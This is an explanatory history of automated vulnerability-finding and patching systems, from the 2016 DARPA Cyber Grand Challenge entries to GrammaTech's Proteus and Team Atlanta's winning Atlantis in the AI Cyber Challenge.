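The group released Zipr as open source in 2019, after removing its dependence on a commercial disassembler. By 2023 it worked best on 64-bit Linux programs, with less mature support for ARM and MIPS processors and for Windows. Hiser and colleagues report that when GrammaTech compared rewriters, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Zipr was the only tool to transform every program successfully.

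Zipr was later used to remove a bottleneck that Xandra had faced. Xandra's fuzzers ran programs inside QEMU, an emulator, to see which code each input reached, and emulation is slow. Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, working with the Virginia group, developed Zafl to fuzz compiled programs as fast as if the source code were available. Zafl uses Zipr to insert the tracking code directly into the program. Hiser and colleagues say that programs prepared this way run as fast, and yield as many bugs, as those prepared by a compiler.

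Other projects used Zipr for defence. In one, the group made several versions of a web server with different memory layouts and ran them in parallel, so that an attack relying on a fixed address would crash at least one. In another, a small drone that detected an attack on its controller switched to a simpler, trusted controller and hovered while the system tried to repair the first. The group was also hardening software for the university's research computing service, but had not yet delivered it to users in 2023.

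### Proteus and VERSATIL

After the final, Davidson hoped systems like Xandra would be protecting networks "in five or six years". GrammaTech turned its share of the technology into a product, Proteus, which finds and patches flaws in compiled programs. In *Proteus*, Bierman (2024) describes merging more than ten tools into one system and moving it from the contest's simplified Linux to Windows.

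Fuzzing was harder on Windows than on Linux. Linux has a system call, fork, that quickly copies a running program, so a fuzzer can start each test from a prepared copy. Windows has no equivalent, so GrammaTech had to build a substitute. This made fuzzing much faster, but Bierman still advised that users might need extra computers to make up for slow performance on Windows.

Proteus's main market was defence. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*, an entry in a Pentagon catalogue of commercial technology, offers it for finding flaws in weapon systems and other critical software. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Automation for DevSecOps Pipelines* says that a major US defence customer received Proteus in 2021 and used it to find and repair flaws in mission-planning software. This was five years after the final, within Davidson's forecast, but Proteus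 was a tool for testing software, not a machine defending a live network. By the company's own account, Proteus raises no false alarms and finds twice as many crashes as conventional fuzzers on the Magma benchmark.

In September 2023 GrammaTech sold its software products division, including CodeSonar, to the investment firm Battery Ventures, which turned the division into a separate company, CodeSecure. GrammaTech kept its research business and Proteus, and the head of its research division, Dan Goodwin, became chief executive.

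A few months later the company entered the AI Cyber Challenge with VERSATIL, which it built on Proteus with the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University. According to GrammaTech (2024), the entry won $1 million as one of the seven best proposals from small businesses. It also won a place in the semifinal.

VERSATIL had to repair source code, which Xandra never saw. In *Our Contender for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Flores Montoya describes the design as a series of filters, in which fast, imprecise tools reduce the amount of code that slower, more exact ones have to check. A language model first picked out suspicious code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, narrowed the list. Fuzzing aimed at the remaining locations then confirmed which flaws were real. As in Xandra, a flaw counted only once an input had triggered it. The rules also required each system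 to name the change to the source code that had introduced the flaw. Language models and an existing repair tool, Darjeeling, proposed patches, which VERSATIL tested and ranked before submitting one.

The semifinal took place in August 2024 and used real software, including the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. Trail of Bits (2024) counted 39 competing teams, while *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, gives 42. DARPA gave $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final (DARPA, 2024). The finalists included Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, but not VERSATIL. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025 (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

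GrammaTech continued to develop Proteus and launched version 4.0 in April 2025, advertising full support for Windows as well as Linux (GrammaTech, 2025). GrammaTech says the US Defense Department's Tradewinds marketplace has since listed Proteus as "Awardable", which makes it eligible for purchase but is not a sale. The company had also promised a limited open-source version once its AI Cyber Challenge project ended, but in August 2026, a year after the challenge's final, its website still described that release as a plan.

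## Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy: designs and later work

The machines that finished fourth to seventh won no prize, but their actions in the final are on public record. The day after the contest, DARPA (2016) announced that it had released all the code the machines had produced while playing, meaning their patches and attacks. Readers have to rely on the builders' descriptions for how the machines worked inside.

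### Rubeus and its decoy

Raytheon's engineers spent two years on Rubeus. They combined static analysis with symbolic execution and drew on the expertise of another, unnamed company, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems and Autonomy*, a 2017 case study from BHEF, a US association of company and university heads. The case study also mentions "continuous machine learning", but doesn't specify what Rubeus was supposed to learn. Cole (2016), in *Cybersecurity*, quotes team member Mike Stevenson as saying that Rubeus used artificial intelligence to guide its search and reasoning when it analysed a program, and to help decide which attacks to launch and when.

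The best-documented part of Rubeus is a decoy, a simple buffer overflow that its team planted in most of its replacement binaries because it knew rivals would download and search them. Price and colleagues describe the decoy without naming the team, but Jordan Wiens, who helped analyse the final for a video, identifies it as Rubeus's (Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*).

The decoy relied on cpuid, an instruction that identifies the processor a program is running on. It returned one result on the contest hardware and another in common analysis environments. Rubeus's replacements checked this result. They ran normally on the contest hardware and took a path to the planted flaw only when run elsewhere.

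The decoy could lead a rival to abandon a working attack on one of Rubeus's services. After Rubeus fielded a replacement containing the decoy, the rival downloaded it and ran it on its own analysis system, where the overflow was easy to find and exploit. The rival then built a new proof of vulnerability and submitted it in place of the old one, but the new proof could not work on the contest hardware, where the referee ran it. Wiens reports that this happened several times, and that Rubeus earned points for defence while its service was still vulnerable to the original attack.

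Each time the trick worked, Rubeus's score for the service doubled, typically from 100 points a round to 200. The rival lost only the 17 to 33 points that a captured flag was usually worth. Like a real patch, the trick was worthwhile if it held an attacker off for more than one round.

Price and colleagues call the decoy an effective countermeasure. But Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, reports that the code that steered a service towards or away from the decoy appears to have had a fault, which crashed the service many times and lowered the team's availability score. It is unclear whether the decoy gained more points than it lost.

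The referees also found that several teams had hidden back doors in their replacements so that they could break into any rival that fielded a copy. No machine copied a patch that contained a back door.

Copying attacks was more common. In a mailing-list exchange that included Wiens, Dave Aitel found it odd that Rubeus had exploited two heap overflows as well as many stack overflows, and asked whether it had copied the heap exploits from a rival. Wiens replied that machines certainly did replay each other's attacks. With good instrumentation, a machine could rerun its recorded traffic locally and see which connections were successful exploits. He did not say whether Rubeus had done this.

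Rubeus also used network filters, which most teams avoided because they could not predict how much a filter would slow a service down. The few filters that teams fielded were simple and cut off connections containing data that looked like the address of the secret page, the target of a type 2 proof.

Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, describes a duel between two unnamed machines in which such a filter stopped an attack. The attacker exploited a stack overflow to read the secret page, and disguised the page's address in its traffic. The defender responded as fast as the rules allowed with a patch that stopped injected code from running on the stack. The attacker got past the patch by rebuilding its exploit from fragments of the program's own code, but this version sent the page's address over the network undisguised. The defender then added a filter that blocked the first few bytes of the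 address, which stopped the attack. Wiens thought even very good human hackers would have needed longer just to land the first exploit.

### Rubeus's bad rounds

Rubeus did well before its scores collapsed in rounds 26 to 29. According to fuzyll's table, it scored more than 3,000 points in every round from 12 to 17. From round 24 to round 33, it scored 9,343 fewer points than the hypothetical machine that did nothing, but it outscored that machine by 2,602 points over the other 86 rounds.

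Lunge Technology's log shows that Rubeus replaced three services in round 24, along with the filters on two of them. In round 27 Rubeus scored 744 points from 15 services. A service with full availability earns at least 100, so at least eight of the 15 were slow, broken or offline, which downtime for the three replaced services cannot account for.

The decoy is an obvious possible cause, because Rubeus had put it in most of its replacements and a fault in it could have crashed many services. Another is a single bad patch that used too much of the shared host's capacity. Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had badly slowed their own services in this way, but they do not say which teams. The log, the scores and the referees' paper are not enough to determine the cause. The builders may not know either. Wiens talked to teams that had no idea why their machines had acted as they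 did, because they had kept too few logs or could not tell which component had started an action.

### What Raytheon did next

Before the final, Stevenson hoped the US military would use the technology to isolate malicious software, patch the flaws it exploited and restore services safely. He would not give a date, since real malware was much larger and more complex than the contest's programs.

A year later, Raytheon was still working on "self-healing systems" based on cyber reasoning, according to a BHEF case study that drew on information from Matthew Heine, a member of Deep Red. BHEF names no product and warns that fully autonomous network defence might be at least another decade away. It is unclear whether any of Rubeus's code ended up in something Raytheon sold or used.

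### Galactica

DARPA's programme for the final describes Galactica as based on "automated binary analysis and hardening", a phrase that would also fit Xandra and most of the other finalists. Professors Dawn Song, George Candea and Heng Yin led Galactica's team with the researcher Chao Zhang. Part of the team worked from Lausanne, Switzerland.

Galactica was a strong attacker in the final but replaced its services too often, including three in round 24 alone. It made about as many submissions as Mechanical Phish, and Mechanical Phish's downtime losses suggest that downtime accounts for only about half of what Galactica lost through availability. The rest probably came from replacements that ran slowly or broke, or from trouble elsewhere on the shared host.

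Almost half of Galactica's deficit against the idle machine built up in just 12 rounds, from 22 to 33. This period overlaps with Rubeus's slump, and both teams had reported cross-talk between services, but the overlap alone doesn't show a common cause. Galactica did much better later, with the highest score of all seven machines in every round from 51 to 56.

### Jima

Jia Song and Jim Alves-Foss, who built Jima with their own tools, also wrote a two-part article about taking part, *A Competitor's Perspective*.

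By the end of round 39, Jima was 9,356 points behind the idle machine. It fell only another 2,707 points behind over the remaining 56 rounds.

From round 9 to round 20, the gap stayed between 265 and 291 points a round. Such a steady gap suggests that the same few services stayed slow or broken and that Jima did not fix them, though the totals cannot show which services. From round 40 to round 45, Jima's score stayed within ten points of the idle machine's, and in round 46 it was 99 points higher.

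### Crspy and Team Atlanta

Crspy finished last in 2016. Some of the people who built it were on the team that won DARPA's next contest of this kind.

That team was Team Atlanta, a joint effort of Georgia Tech and its research institute, two Samsung research groups and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. After the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal in August 2024, Team Atlanta wrote that "many" of its members had worked on Crspy's bug finding and exploit generation. Crspy's main weakness was availability. From round 27 to round 92 it trailed the idle machine by an average of 316 points a round, as if one or two of its 15 services were always down.

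Three of the nine disekt members listed in DARPA's programme, Taesoo Kim, Yeongjin Jang and Insu Yun, are also named on the technical report on Team Atlanta's system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which lists 46 authors. That is fewer than "many" suggests, though either list may omit other Crspy veterans.

Team Atlanta's members recalled that the scoring rules had shaped the results of the 2016 contest. In their view, machines that acted reactively and put availability ahead of fixing bugs tended to score higher, because exploiting flaws was so much harder than patching them. Shellphish's recalculations of its own score support this view.

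They expected the new contest to favour language models, so they planned to use the models with static analysis to spot suspicious source code, and to train their own models on past bugs and fixes. To measure progress, they assembled a set of test programs in C, some of them DARPA's programs from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. They did not directly reuse Crspy's software.

Team Atlanta had to change much of its plan when the rules came out, because a system had to prove a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it. The team's example is a known bug in the Linux kernel, in which the kernel allocates memory according to one size and copies data according to another, without checking that the two match. A person can spot this by reading the code, but triggering it requires setting up the right kind of network connection and then sending a message with a carefully chosen false length. A fuzzer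 that finds a bug nearly always has the triggering input already, so the team turned back towards fuzzing, which had dominated in 2016.

Patching had changed more. In 2016 a machine could add a stack canary to every function in a program without knowing where the flaw was. A canary is a secret value stored next to a function's return address, where an overflow would overwrite it before reaching the address. The program checks the canary before the function returns. In the AI Cyber Challenge a patch had to correct the fault in the source code and leave the program's behaviour intact, and the organisers kept some of their tests private. In the semifinal Team Atlanta submitted a patch that stopped the crash and passed every public test but failed the private ones.

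### How Atlantis won

After winning the final in August 2025 with its system Atlantis, Team Atlanta put reliability first among its lessons. Hours before the deadline, the members had discovered that Atlantis would refuse to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule they had added to protect the testing code. In the last rehearsal, the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. The same naming in the final would have switched off patching altogether, but none of the projects there had such a name.

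Their main protection against failures like this was to build three separate bug finders, one for C, one for Java and one for any language, so that if one failed, the others would carry on. The three shared as little as possible and used different methods. The C system modified programs heavily as it compiled them and made light use of language models, while the multi-language system modified programs lightly and used language models heavily.

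Atlantis used language models alongside the older techniques. The new contest used large open-source programs, and the team found that even leading symbolic execution tools could not handle them without a lot of extra engineering. The language models helped conventional tools where those tools performed poorly, made guesses that other components could safely ignore, and explored a codebase on their own.

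For patches, the team ran up to six agents with different approaches and tested each result by running the triggering input again. It limited the number because a single test could take more than ten minutes on a program such as nginx. Atlantis could also produce patches for bugs it had no triggering input for, but after much debate the team decided not to submit them. The scoring multiplied a team's points by an accuracy factor:

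accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of submissions that were correct. Theori, another finalist, submitted some patches without a triggering input, and three of these were correct. Its overall accuracy was 44 per cent, which gave it a factor of about 0.90. Atlantis had an accuracy of 91 per cent and a factor of 0.9999. The formula penalised errors lightly, so caution gained Atlantis about a tenth over Theori on this factor. Most of Atlantis's lead came from other parts of the score, since it earned roughly as many points as the second and third teams combined.

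The finalists' systems also found 18 previously unknown bugs in real software, 6 in C or C++ and 12 in Java. Atlantis found three of each, counting one it had found in the database SQLite during the semifinal.

Team Atlanta does not mention reusing Crspy's code in its accounts of the two events, and does not mention Crspy at all in its account of the final. Crspy, which worked on small compiled programs for DECREE, had little in common with Atlantis, which worked on the source code of large projects.

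Atlantis itself has been easier to put to later use. According to *SoK*, DARPA arranged for all the finalists' systems to become open source. The winning version needs a large cloud installation, so after the final the team began work on a simpler one that runs on a single workstation. The team also gave half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep Atlantis searching open-source projects for bugs.
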